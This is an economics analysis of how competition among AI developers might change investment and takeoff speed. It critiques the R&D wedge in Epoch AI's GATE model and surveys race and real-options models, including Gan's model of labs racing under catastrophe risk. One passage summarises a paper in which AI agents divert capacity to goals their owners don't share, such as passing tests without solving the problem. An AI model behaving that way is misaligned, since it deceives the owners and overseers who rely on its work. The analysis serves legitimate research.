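In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the wedge as dividing research investment by ξ. The planner then believes that a budget of I_S has the effect of a budget of I_S ÷ ξ. But the documentation gives the effect of one more dollar on the growth of software efficiency as

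θ × λ × S^(−φ) × (I_S ÷ ξ)^(λ−1)

This seems to be a mistake. If the planner thinks only one dollar in ξ counts, the effect of another dollar should also be divided by ξ, but the formula lacks that factor. Without it, a larger ξ makes the whole expression larger, because λ is below 1 and the exponent λ − 1 is negative. As printed, the wedge makes research look more attractive to the planner, the opposite of what Epoch says it does. The formula for hardware has the same problem.

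With the factor restored, the wedge works in the right direction but is surprisingly weak. The planner undervalues the last dollar of research by a factor of ξ^λ, which is only 1.34 when λ is 0.14 and ξ is 8. Epoch also describes the wedge as making the planner underestimate the returns to research by a factor of ξ, which would be a much stronger effect. The table compares the three versions for ξ = 8, assuming that the value of better software stays the same and that research actually works as well as it does without the wedge.

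| Version of the wedge | Perceived return on another dollar | Research spending | Growth of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | 6 times higher | 8 times higher | 34% higher |
| Missing factor restored | 25% lower | 29% lower | 5% lower |
| Return itself divided by 8 | 88% lower | 91% lower | 29% lower |

These figures come from the formulas, not from runs of GATE. The program behind the online version may not contain the printed mistake. The published total of $25 trillion doesn't show whether it does, because if most of that money goes to chips, even a 91% cut in research could leave the total nearly unchanged.

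Epoch is also inconsistent about whether the wedge affects only the planner's beliefs. In one description, the planner underestimates the returns to research when it makes its plan and never revises the plan, even though the simulation applies the true returns. But in the documentation, Epoch says that the wedge also lowers the social return to research. If so, research would actually become less effective in the version with the missing factor restored, and efficiency growth would fall by 29% instead of 5%.

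The version that divides the return by ξ matches the economics most closely. If firms capture an eighth of the value of their research, they should value its results at an eighth of what the planner does, but the research should remain equally productive. Anyone comparing the wedge with an equilibrium rule should program this version directly and check that spending falls as ξ rises.

### Why a wedge cannot stand in for rivalry

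Epoch uses a planner partly to avoid assumptions about market structure. It also says that the planner's problem is simpler to state and solve, and that the solution shows what the economy could do with few market failures.

Epoch also acknowledges drawbacks to assuming a coordinated planner. The model may get the pace and pattern of AI progress wrong, because real AI companies compete, have market power and choose when to release what they have built. It also has no market prices, wages or interest rates to compare with real ones. Epoch's first suggestion for future work is a market version of GATE, which would show whether the current model's predictions about growth and investment still hold.

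Epoch AI asked the economist Ben Golub to review GATE. He was enthusiastic and recommended publishing it, though he worried that it fixes how strongly human and AI work depend on each other, which will probably change as AI improves. On the planner, he noted that a competitive market would make the same choices under the welfare theorem, except where research spillovers occur. Even that exception could disappear if researchers earned enough from patents and similar rights.

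Golub then raised the opposite possibility, that firms in a market where the winner takes nearly everything may overinvest for a while to strengthen their claim to future monopoly profits. This acts like a subsidy to research. He thought such wedges were easy to add and could have large effects on timelines.

GATE's existing wedge, ξ, cannot represent such a subsidy. It is the ratio of research's value to society to its value to the firm that pays for it. The earlier project with large spillovers has a ξ of 2.5 ($150 million ÷ $60 million), so the firm invests too little. The business-stealing project has a ξ of one third ($40 million ÷ $120 million), so the firm invests too much. Every setting above 1 makes the planner undervalue research. Epoch says users can explore overinvestment with the wedge, but the lowest setting it lists is 2.

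Allowing values below 1 would be a small change to the program. With a wedge of one third, research spending would be about 1.2 times as high if only the perceived budget changes, or 3.6 times as high if the perceived return triples. The modeler would still have to choose ξ, and that choice would determine in advance whether competition increases or reduces research. An equilibrium rule would calculate the ratio from the number of firms, how easily they copy each other and how much a leader earns. The ratio could also change during takeoff, for instance if copying gets harder or one firm pulls ahead, whereas ξ stays constant throughout a run.

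GATE's wedge applies to research, not chip spending, so it also omits rivalry over chips. A firm that expects the largest training run to win the market has a reason to buy more chips than a planner would. The wedge also does not capture how competition splits the world's training computation into smaller runs. GATE puts all of that computation into a single continuous run, which Epoch AI defends by arguing that a handful of runs at large companies already account for most of it.

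Golub also questioned whether the market does too little AI research. Companies ignore some of the harm their research may do to others, such as the risk of losing control of weapons, just as they ignore some of its benefits. GATE's planner also leaves this harm out of its welfare calculation. If it were included, the planner would choose less research, and a market that invests less than GATE's default path might still be investing too much.

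## Writing the investment problem of several competing firms

GATE's planner makes every decision in its economy, so a modeler who replaces it must first choose who makes each one. AI developers would choose their own chips and software research, chip designers and manufacturers would choose hardware research, households would decide how much to save, and ordinary companies would buy buildings and machines. A modeler who mainly cares about AI spending can instead let n competing developers choose the chip and software budgets and leave everything else to the planner.

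Each developer i then chooses its yearly spending on chips, I_Qi, and on software research, I_Si, to maximize the present value of its profits:

value of firm i = sum over all years t of e^(−ρt) × (R_i − I_Qi − I_Si)

R_i is the firm's revenue in that year and ρ is the return its investors require. GATE's equations for chips and software still apply, except that every firm has its own chip stock and software efficiency. R_i rises with the firm's own chips and software and usually falls when its rivals improve theirs. Neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model contains such a revenue function, so the modeler has to write one.

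A firm stops spending when its last dollar brings in extra revenue with a present value of exactly $1. The planner's condition has the same form but counts different benefits. If both discount the future at the same rate, then

firm's gain from another dollar = society's gain − users' gain − rivals' gain from copying + revenue taken from rivals

Users gain because they pay less for an AI service than it is worth to them. The capture rate, φ, is the share of AI's social value that the investing firms receive as revenue, and users keep the rest. The copying term is the spillover, and the last term is business stealing. Subtracting the users' gain and the spillover pushes spending below the planner's level, while business stealing pushes it up.

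A high cost of capital also lowers spending. GATE's planner requires a return of about 8% when consumption grows by 2% a year. If a firm's investors require 13%, perhaps because they cannot insure themselves against the risks of AI, the firm values a payoff five years away 22% less than the planner does.

### A one-period example

The balance of these forces is easiest to see when firms choose their budgets only once. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published model. Total spending X creates social value of

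V = A × X^λ

A sets the scale, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well returns hold up as spending grows. This λ applies to the value of all AI spending, whereas GATE's applies only to the speed of research. The planner spends until the last dollar creates a dollar of value:

λ × A × X^(λ−1) = 1

The firms collect φ × V between them and divide it in proportion to their spending, so a firm that spends x_i earns a profit of φ × V × (x_i ÷ X) − x_i. Another dollar raises its revenue in two ways. It makes the total slightly larger, and it gives the firm a larger share of the whole. When all n firms spend the same amount, the last dollar pays for itself if

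φ × A × X^(λ−1) × (n − 1 + λ) ÷ n = 1

Dividing this condition by the planner's gives the result:

equilibrium spending ÷ planner's spending = [φ(n − 1 + λ) ÷ (nλ)]^(1/(1−λ))

In the table, λ is 0.5 and A is set so that the planner spends $100 billion to create $200 billion of value.

| Number of firms | Total spending if φ = 0.3 | Total spending if φ = 0.8 | Capture rate at which firms match the planner |
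|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 billion | $64 billion | 1.00 |
| 2 | $20 billion | $144 billion | 0.67 |
| 4 | $28 billion | $196 billion | 0.57 |
| 10 | $32 billion | $231 billion | 0.53 |
| Very many | $36 billion | $256 billion | 0.50 |

In this model, rivalry always raises total spending above what one firm would choose, but that spending exceeds the planner's level only when the capture rate is high. Four firms spend 0.28 times the planner's amount at a capture rate of 0.3 and 1.96 times that amount at 0.8.

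A single firm has no rivals to take revenue from, so it invests only to create new revenue. When there are many firms, each bases its investment on the average return per dollar, because that is what its own dollar earns. Returns diminish, so this average is higher than the new revenue created by the last dollar invested, and the difference comes from rivals' revenue.

With four firms, the effects of the last dollar add up as follows.

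| Who gains or loses from the last dollar | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that spends it | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Its three rivals | −$0.43 | −$0.43 |
| Users | +$1.33 | +$0.14 |
| Society as a whole | +$1.90 | +$0.71 |

The bottom row corresponds to GATE's R&D wedge. The wedge is below 1 in the right-hand column, which corresponds to the overinvestment Golub described in his review for Epoch AI.

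The result depends on λ as much as on φ. Four firms invest as much as the planner would at a capture rate of 0.25 if λ is 0.2, and 0.84 if λ is 0.8. When λ is low, returns diminish quickly, so the last dollar a firm invests creates little new value but still wins the firm a share of a large existing pool. Firms therefore overspend at much lower capture rates.

The cost of capital enters as a discount factor that multiplies the capture rate φ. If the payoff comes after five years and investors require an annual return five percentage points above the planner's discount rate, a capture rate of 0.8 is effectively reduced to 0.62. Four firms then spend 1.19 times the planner's amount instead of 1.96 times.

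When firms copy each other, rivalry can lower total spending instead of raising it. Suppose copying causes firms to split a fraction σ of their combined revenue equally, regardless of spending, and the rest in proportion to spending. The term in brackets becomes φ((1 − σ)(n − 1) + λ) ÷ (nλ). With four firms, λ of 0.5 and φ of 0.8, total spending falls from 1.96 times the planner's to exactly the planner's when σ is one third. When σ is one half, the four firms together spend as much as one firm would alone. If they share all revenue equally, they spend only 4% of the planner's amount, because each would rather rely on the others' research.

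The ratio of the firms' budgets to the planner's affects takeoff length mainly if it changes between the 20% and 100% milestones. If the capture rate of four firms rose from 0.3 to 0.8 during takeoff, their spending relative to the planner's would rise about sevenfold, or by 0.85 orders of magnitude (OOMs). That increase equals about two years of growth at the rate in Davidson's toy model, 0.4 OOMs a year, provided that chip prices stay the same and supply keeps up.

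### Races for a single prize

Dividing revenue in proportion to spending also describes the expected result of a simple race. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models n identical firms competing for one discovery, where the first to make it takes the whole prize. Each firm pays for its research up front. A larger budget gives a firm a higher hazard rate, meaning a greater chance of making the discovery at any given moment if nobody has made it yet. A firm's chance of eventually winning is its hazard rate divided by the sum of all the firms' hazard rates. If hazard rates are proportional to budgets, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

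Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of firms rises, at least from two firms upward. The discovery still comes sooner because more firms are trying, as long as the others cut their budgets only slightly when one firm raises its own. For a given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society. Too many firms also enter if research has increasing returns at small scales, so that a second million dollars buys more than the first.

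The first of these results depends on when firms pay. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) replaces Loury's single payment for research with a yearly expense that ends once somebody makes the discovery. Each firm then spends more when rivals enter, instead of less. In both models, another rival makes it more likely that a firm's spending is wasted, but in Lee and Wilde's the rival also shortens the time for which the firm has to pay, which reduces its loss if it doesn't make the discovery first.

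In this example, the prize is $100 billion, the interest rate is 5%, and a firm that spends x billion dollars has a hazard rate of 5% × √x a year. "Coordinated" means that the same number of firms spend what is best for all of them together.

| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid up front (Loury)** | | |
| Spending per firm | $12.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Spending per lab if coordinated | $4.0 billion | $1.7 billion |
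| Expected wait for the discovery | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| **Paid yearly until discovery (Lee and Wilde)** | | |
| Spending per firm | $3.6 billion a year | $4.8 billion a year |
| Spending per lab if coordinated | $1.3 billion a year | $0.8 billion a year |
| Expected wait for the discovery | 5.3 years | 2.3 years |

AI developers have both up-front and ongoing costs. A company that buys chips or builds a data center pays up front, although it can use them for something else if it loses. Salaries and rented computing power are closer to the ongoing costs in Lee and Wilde's model. A modeler who includes both kinds of cost in a takeoff model would not need to choose between the two results, but the mix would affect how firms respond to a new competitor.

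Firms overspend in both halves of the table under the assumption that the winner's prize equals the discovery's value to society. If users keep part of that value, firms can instead spend less than the coordinated level, but in this example only when the prize is a very small share of the social value. With payment up front, two firms would match the coordinated level if the prize were 22% of the social value, and four firms would match it if the prize were 10%. These shares are far below the 57% in the one-period example because the firms here compete over time. A firm can win the entire prize by making the discovery a few months sooner, while society gains only a little from the earlier date.

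It is unclear how well such a race describes AI. In these models, research ends once one firm finishes, and the others get nothing. AI developers, by contrast, release one system after another, and several can earn revenue at once. The race may better describe one stage of takeoff, such as a contest to be first to automate AI research, if being first gave a company a lead that others could not close.

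### Products that replace one another

In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, Aghion and Howitt (1990) studied a sequence of innovations, each of which makes the previous one obsolete. A firm with a new product ignores the loss to the firm it displaces, so a free market tends to produce too many innovations and too much growth. The innovations also tend to be too small, which partly offsets the excess growth.

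These results describe an economy in balanced growth, where the average growth rate stays constant, whereas during a takeoff it would change. Still, the same mechanism affects the capture rate, which the one-period example held fixed.

A firm that displaces a rival expects another firm to displace it in turn. Suppose a new AI model earns $10 billion a year and investors want a 10% return. If the model never became obsolete, it would be worth $100 billion. If rivals replaced it at a hazard rate of 0.5 per year, or after two years on average, it would be worth $10 billion ÷ (0.10 + 0.50), or about $17 billion. Faster progress therefore reduces what a firm can expect to earn from each model, even if users value the model just as much.

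Investment could slow during takeoff, since firms would have less time to earn back their costs as AI progress accelerated. But the total revenue available to firms would also grow as AI became able to do more tasks. An equilibrium rule has to account for both effects, and fixing φ at one value for the whole run leaves out the first.

### Losing the option to wait

Uncertainty gives a firm a reason to delay an investment that it cannot undo. Suppose a project costs $100 million, and the firm will learn by next year whether it is worth $150 million or $70 million, with equal probability. Investing today gives an expected profit of $10 million. Waiting is better because the firm can then invest only in the good case, for an expected profit of $25 million, or about $23 million today at a discount rate of 10%.

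This changes when a rival is ready to take the opportunity first. If waiting means losing the project, the firm compares $10 million with nothing and invests today. Economists call this preemption, and fear of it can make firms invest as soon as they expect to break even. That would increase spending early in a takeoff, when AI's value is still uncertain.

Competition does not always have this effect. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) examined two identical firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start researching the same patentable discovery. The patent's value fluctuates randomly until one firm wins it, and each firm decides how valuable the patent must become before it starts. Weeds notes that earlier patent-race models, including those of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), treated the value of success as known, so the firms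 in them had no reason to delay.

In the first of two possible patterns, one firm starts early to preempt the other, which follows later. The leader starts at the point where leading and following are equally attractive, so competition to be first eliminates the advantage of leading. Both firms start sooner than they would if they coordinated.

In the second pattern, both firms hold back and then start together. Once a leader starts, the follower has less reason to wait, because the leader might make the discovery at any moment. The follower therefore reacts quickly and the leader's advantage is brief, so neither firm wants to start first. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one begins the final sprint.

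The next table applies Weeds's formulas to two invented cases. Both use an interest rate of 10% and a patent value with no trend. Each entry is the patent value at which a lab starts, as a multiple of the project's cost.

| | Discovery rate 20% a year, volatility 30% | Discovery rate 5% a year, volatility 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First lab, if coordinated | 2.9 | 17.3 |
| Second lab, if coordinated | 11.0 | 23.3 |
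| First lab, with preemption | 1.7 | 9.1 |
| Second lab, with preemption | 3.7 | 15.5 |
| Both labs, with joint delay | not an equilibrium | 20.0 |

In the left-hand case, one firm would gain too much by breaking away, so joint delay cannot last. In the right-hand case, rivals can start their first lab later than a coordinated pair would. They then start the second lab too early, which produces a burst of research after a long quiet period.

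Joint delay becomes more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, discovery is less likely in any given year, or the interest rate is higher. Even where joint delay is possible, preemption is also an equilibrium. Weeds expects firms to choose joint delay because both do better that way. This is plausible for two firms that understand each other well, but less so for companies that suspect each other of secretly starting early.

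Spillovers would strengthen the case for waiting. Weeds points out that if a firm's research makes its rival's research more productive, each has a reason to let the other go first. A shortage of skilled workers would weaken it, since the first firm to start could hire the best researchers.

If the firms switched from delaying together to racing, the change would resemble the wake-up in Davidson's model, except that the firms' own reasons for waiting would determine when they switched.

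Weeds's model has only two firms, and each makes a single decision. With three or more, the leader and the followers may no longer earn equal profits, and the analysis becomes much harder. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) also covers only two firms, but it allows for more general revenue streams. It identifies when firms can avoid mutually destructive preemption and when delay is impossible.

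### What a dynamic version has to specify

A takeoff model covers many years, and firms change their budgets as AI improves. The modeler therefore has to specify several choices that were implicit in the one-period example.

**The number of firms and entry.** The modeler can fix n or let firms enter whenever they expect to profit. In the one-period example, with a capture rate of 0.8, four firms would each earn $7 billion in profit and five would each earn $4.6 billion. If entry costs $5 billion, for instance to assemble a research team, four firms enter. At a capture rate of 0.3, only one enters, because two would earn just $3.4 billion each. Total spending, excluding entry costs, is then $9 billion, compared with $28 billion if n were fixed at four. Entry therefore makes spending more sensitive to the capture rate.

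Entry can also shrink the largest training run. At a capture rate of 0.8, one firm spends $64 billion, while four firms spend $49 billion each. Total spending roughly triples, but the largest single budget falls by about a quarter. A takeoff model in which capabilities depend on the largest run could therefore show slower progress with more competition, unless the firms pool their computing power or learn from each other's models.

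**How fast firms copy ideas.** The fraction σ was fixed, but copying takes time. Under a simple dynamic rule, each firm would close the same fraction of its software efficiency gap with the leader every year. At a rate of 50%, a firm that begins 1 OOM behind is 0.5 OOMs behind after one year and 0.25 after two, if the leader makes no further progress. Rapid copying discourages research, but it also lets every firm build on the best available algorithms, so the same total budget achieves more.

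In a single period, firms that care only about expected profit have the same incentive to invest whether they share a market or enter a lottery for all of it. Over several periods the two cases differ, because sharing keeps every firm in business and investing, while a lottery leaves one winner. That winner then invests as the single-firm row of the earlier table describes, so investment could rise during the race and fall after it.

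The contest can also lack an equilibrium in fixed budgets if the outcome depends too strongly on spending. If the biggest spender always took everything, the firm in second place would want to spend either slightly more than the leader or nothing, and the leader would want to spend only just enough to stay ahead. No set of budgets would satisfy every firm, so firms would have to choose their budgets at random, which is awkward to put into a takeoff model. Including some luck in who wins, as in Loury's race, avoids the problem.

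A model of competing firms must specify what each firm knows and expects. A firm might know its rivals' chip purchases but not the quality of their algorithms. It also needs beliefs about how much computation full automation requires and what its rivals will do next. GATE's standard planner knows the computation requirement from the start and has no rivals. Giving firms the same perfect knowledge makes them less realistic, but it makes the two models easier to compare, because any difference in spending then comes from competition rather than ignorance.

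### Plans and reactions

Economists distinguish two main ways that firms form expectations about rivals over time. In an open-loop equilibrium, each firm chooses its whole investment path at the start. This path may depend on outside events, such as the growth of demand, but not on what rivals actually buy. Each firm's path is the best response to the others' paths, and no firm can revise its path if a rival departs from its own.

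In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, each firm has a rule that sets its spending according to the current state, meaning every fact that affects future profits. In a takeoff model, this would include each firm's chips and software. The rules must be best responses to each other from every state the firms might reach, including states they do not expect. A firm deciding whether to buy more chips must therefore consider how its rivals would respond next year.

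*Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) gives a shorter definition, in which strategies "depend only on payoff-relevant variables". A firm therefore cannot punish a rival for breaking a promise three years ago unless the breach still affects payoffs, for example through a larger stock of chips.

The choice affects how much firms invest. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) compares the two in a model that Steven Grenadier introduced in 2002. Demand for a product fluctuates, and firms can add capacity at any time but never remove it. In open-loop equilibrium, firms invest whenever the price rises above a fixed threshold.

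If demand has a price elasticity of γ, so that a 1% price cut raises sales by about γ%, n equal firms invest once the price reaches nγ ÷ (nγ − 1) times the level at which new capacity just breaks even. With γ at 1.5, one firm waits until the price is 3 times the break-even level, two firms until it is 1.5 times, and four until it is 1.2 times. More competition makes firms invest earlier, but some of the value of waiting remains.

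Steg, building on earlier work by Back and Paulsen, objects that the open-loop plans are not credible. If one firm bought extra capacity first, its rival would want to change its plan, but an open-loop plan does not allow this. The equilibrium therefore leaves out preemption by assumption.

When Steg let two firms react to each other, the simplest strategies led to what he calls a "preemption trap". If both firms invest whenever the price reaches a fixed threshold, the only equilibrium threshold is the break-even price. The two firms then behave like a perfectly competitive industry, and new capacity earns no more than the normal return.

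Firms can escape the trap with more responsive strategies. In these equilibria, the threshold also depends on the larger firm's size. If that firm expands too early, both firms later invest at lower prices, which reduces its future profits. The threat is credible because carrying it out is in each firm's interest. The smaller firm invests alone until it catches up, and then the two grow together.

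These results apply to two identical firms that sell the same product and face steady technology, so they do not transfer directly to AI. They do show how much the timing of investment can depend on how firms expect each other to react, even when costs and demand stay the same. Open-loop equilibrium is easier to compute for a first version of a takeoff model, but it would leave out one reason to expect a race.

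### More than one answer

Steg found a range of equilibria that differ in the price at which the two firms first invest. If γ is 1.5, this price can be anywhere from break-even to 1.5 times break-even. The upper end equals the open-loop threshold for two firms. The margin above break-even shrinks as the firms grow, so a 50% margin would fall to 5% once both firms had ten times as much capacity. The equilibria could therefore differ most at the start of a takeoff that multiplies chip stocks many times over.

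Weeds's model also has a range of equilibria in the joint-delay case. Two are preemptive, with a different firm leading in each. The firms could also agree to start together at any point within an interval, and neither would want to depart from that point alone.

Multiple equilibria make it harder to measure the effect of competition. If a modeler raises the capture rate slightly and takeoff becomes a year shorter, the higher rate might have caused the change directly, or the program might have converged to a different equilibrium that already existed at the lower rate. Readers couldn't tell which had happened from a report of only one run.

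When the model has several equilibria, the modeler can choose a selection rule in advance, such as the equilibrium with the highest profits, as Weeds does, or one in which identical firms behave alike. Starting the search from many guesses can reveal other equilibria, though it can't prove that none remain. The modeler can then report the shortest and longest takeoffs found instead of a single number.

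Restricting what firms can choose may also remove the problem. Abbring and colleagues proved that a market with at most two firms has essentially one equilibrium if firms decide only whether to enter, continue or leave, and if the firm with better technology never leaves while a weaker rival stays. Computing an example took them about ten seconds on a laptop-class processor. But firms in their model cannot choose how much to invest, a choice that a takeoff model needs. Other researchers have computed multiple equilibria in broader models that include this choice, and theorists know little about the full set of equilibria in those models.

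Abbring and colleagues suggest using their solution as the starting point for richer models. The modeler would begin with the version with one equilibrium, gradually add the missing choices, and track how the solution changes. The modeler would then at least see if the solution split into several.

Computation also limits the number of firms. If three quantities describe each firm, such as its chips, software and cash, and each quantity can take ten values, each firm has 1,000 possible states. Two firms have a million combinations and four have a trillion, before counting the state of the wider economy. Treating identical firms as interchangeable reduces the trillion by a factor of at most 24. Open-loop equilibrium avoids this growth because each firm needs only one path. Four firms with two budgets each over GATE's 160 years would choose 1,280 numbers, compared with 800 for the planner.

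## What published models with competing firms have found

Nobody appears to have published a takeoff model in which several profit-seeking developers choose their own budgets. Searches of preprints posted since the start of 2025 found none, but could have missed older work or work published elsewhere.

Existing models cover parts of the problem. One includes rival labs in a takeoff, but their supply of chips grows at a preset rate. In others, firms or households choose how much to invest, but their choices do not affect how fast AI improves. In some growth models, AI speeds up its own development and earns the money for more chips, but no firm has a rival.

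### Rival labs with a preset supply of chips

The closest match is a working paper by Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three identical labs. In the model, takeoff starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Davidson's milestones are 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

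Each lab chooses only what share of its computing power goes to making AI more capable, and it keeps that share throughout. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, so labs don't choose how many chips to buy.

A lab's payoff is

chance of avoiding catastrophe × discount for the time taken × (B + Π × chance of winning the prize)

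Every lab receives B if no catastrophe happens, and Π is a prize for commercial leadership, worth three times B. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year before both of its rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

Faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would leave every lab with nothing, because safety research has less time to make progress. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Gan takes this figure from the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range.

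The table compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three labs to maximize their combined payoff. Each of the two middle rows shows the result when one reason to race is removed. Gan reports the research shares, and the numbers of months come from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| | Catastrophe risk of 75% at full speed | Catastrophe risk of 25% at full speed |
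|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% on research, 18 months | 50% on research, 18 months |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the risk it creates | 3.1%, 37 months | 3.1%, 37 months |
| Racing, but finishing early does not help win the prize | 0.33%, 55 months | 5.2%, 33 months |
| Common rule | 0.06%, 69 months | 0.72%, 48 months |

The top and bottom rows differ because a lab loses more by delaying a month alone than by delaying together with its rivals. In the 75% case, a racing lab that finishes a month later loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win. Its delay also raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 2.75%, which exactly offsets these losses, so the lab has no reason to slow down. If all three labs slowed down together, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise by about 8.3%, and each lab would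 lose only the 0.25% because its odds of winning wouldn't change.

The 18 months is an input, also from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then set how strongly the prize rewards an early finish to match that share. If an early finish mattered half as much, the labs would put 8% into research and take 29 months. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in the maximum of 95% and take 14.6 months. The model can therefore estimate how much longer takeoff would last under a common rule, but not how fast competing labs would go.

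The number of labs also matters. Two labs take 28 months, while four or five reach the 95% maximum and take 14.6 months. But the model gives each extra lab its own full supply of chips, so it leaves out how competition can shrink training runs by dividing the world's chips.

Copying slows research greatly in Gan's model. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Similarly, in the earlier one-period example, firms that shared all their revenue spent only 4% of what a planner would. Restraint by a single lab has a much smaller effect. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% and still finish in about 20 months.

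### Why the 69 months is not the answer

In Gan's model, competition makes takeoff almost four times faster than a planner would choose, but only because of the risk of catastrophe, which is the labs' sole reason to go slowly. Revenue from customers does not count towards their payoff, so they lose nothing by using computing power for research. Without the risk, racing labs and labs under a common rule would both choose 95% and finish in 14.6 months.

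GATE and the Full Takeoff Model leave out catastrophe, so this difference would not appear in them. The common rule isn't a planner rule in GATE's sense, because it maximizes the labs' payoff without counting anyone else's welfare.

Gan's equations are still useful for seeing how much chip purchases could matter. The following calculations keep the research share at 50% and change only each lab's supply of chips.

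| Each lab's supply of chips | Takeoff |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months | 22 months |
| Doubles every 6 months (as in the model) | 18 months |
| Doubles every 4 months | 15 months |
| Doubles every 6 months, from twice the starting stock | 14 months |
| Doubles every 6 months, from ten times the starting stock | 8 months |

An equilibrium rule would determine which row applies. The effects are moderate because quadrupling research computing power only doubles the speed of research in this model. For the same reason, the common rule must cut research to less than 1/800 of the racing level to make takeoff about four times as long.

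A computed equilibrium in Gan's model can also be wrong. When Gan assumes a nine-month takeoff, the usual condition for a lab's best choice can hold at a research share of 50% even though that is the lab's worst choice. If its rivals choose 50%, the lab would do better by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. Anyone solving for several firms' budgets should therefore check each firm's alternatives directly, including the extremes.

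Other recent models of AI races are about when to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms' technologies advance at the same fixed speed until each firm stops for good. A firm continues as long as further progress raises its profits by a larger percentage per year than the yearly risk of disaster. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both go at least as far as a monopolist would. If they learn only after a long delay, both may continue until disaster strikes. The model determines how far AI development goes, but spending cannot change how fast it gets there.

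In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can race or hold back while safety research catches up. Racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, holding back is an equilibrium when the risk is high, and both are equilibria at intermediate levels of risk. Shared risk could therefore be another source of multiple equilibria in a takeoff model. *Racing to the Precipice*, an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, deals even less with investment. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a one-time race in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed.

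### Firms that choose how much AI to build

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* includes an investment decision in which many small, identical firms choose how much AI computing capacity to install. Each extra unit costs more than the last. The firms sell the same product at a market price that none is large enough to affect, and there is no prize to divide.

AI agents then decide how to use the capacity. They use some of it for useful work and divert the rest to goals their owners don't share, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely.

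In the main example, firms install 1 unit of capacity each, while the best amount for society is about 0.86. At the market's level, another unit costs 0.200 in terms of household welfare, and is worth 0.200 to the firm but only 0.141 to society. Firms overlook three effects:

- When all firms expand, wages rise. Useful work needs human labor as well as AI, so it becomes less profitable and the agents divert more capacity.
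- More diversion raises the risk of a common loss, which lowers the expected income from useful work and encourages still more diversion.
- The common loss itself becomes more likely.

If owners could prevent all diversion, the market and the planner would choose the same capacity. This follows from the welfare theorem, since the firms are small, there are no spillovers, and nothing else distorts their choices. The overinvestment in this model therefore comes from diversion by misbehaving AI, and would add to any effect of business stealing.

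Firms can also invest too little in AI. Suppose one industry makes devices, another makes software, and buyers want both. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so useful work becomes more attractive to the AI agents in software companies and they divert less. Device makers ignore this benefit when they decide how much to invest. In one numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one industry and lowers it in the other.

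Firms install capacity only once in this example, so it cannot be used to calculate takeoff speed. A 14% cut in effective compute is about 0.07 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or roughly two months of progress at the rate of 0.4 OOMs a year in Davidson's toy model. A constant cut of this size would delay both milestones equally, so the length of takeoff would not change. The paper also has a version in which households build up AI capacity over many years, but it does not establish whether the market overinvests in that version.

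Price competition can limit how much AI firms build. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) model a government that builds renewable power and an AI developer that then chooses its system's capability, x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The energy needed is proportional to x^(1+α), where α is at least 0. If α is 1, doubling capability takes four times as much energy.

If what customers will pay grows at least as fast as energy use, the developer pushes towards the highest capability, even if that requires fossil power. If it grows more slowly, energy costs limit the capability the developer pursues. A small change in demand could therefore lead to a large jump in investment, which a model that assumes steady spending growth would not show.

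Gui and Dai extend their model by adding a competing developer. Competition lowers profit margins, which makes both firms more sensitive to the cost of energy. In a market of moderate size, this encourages them to use renewable power. In a large enough market, margins stay high enough for both to build the most capable AI they can with fossil power. Competition lowers the capture rate, but its effect on investment depends on market size. The market for AI would grow greatly during takeoff, so the effect could be strong at the start and disappear later. The model covers only one period, so it cannot be used to test this.

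*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) looks more closely at how a profit-maximizing company should train a large language model. It assumes a monopoly and leaves competition to future work. It also leaves out AI that speeds up AI research, so it could supply part of an equilibrium investment rule but does not model a takeoff.

### Competing to own AI

The largest effect of rivalry on investment comes from a model of households. In Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI will one day replace all human labor, and the wages will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth on the day this happens:

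household's share = (its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ, scaled so that the shares add up to the whole

A household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labor than the average household if λ is 1, and 46% more if λ is 4. The total amount of AI labor is fixed, so this is pure business stealing, in which one household's gain is entirely other households' loss.

With λ at 1, households at first save about 80% of output. Without the competition, their saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years. They run down their capital because they expect to be much richer later. GATE's planner has the same reason to consume more now, but in Maresca's model competition outweighs this reason, even though all households save equally and none ends up with a larger share.

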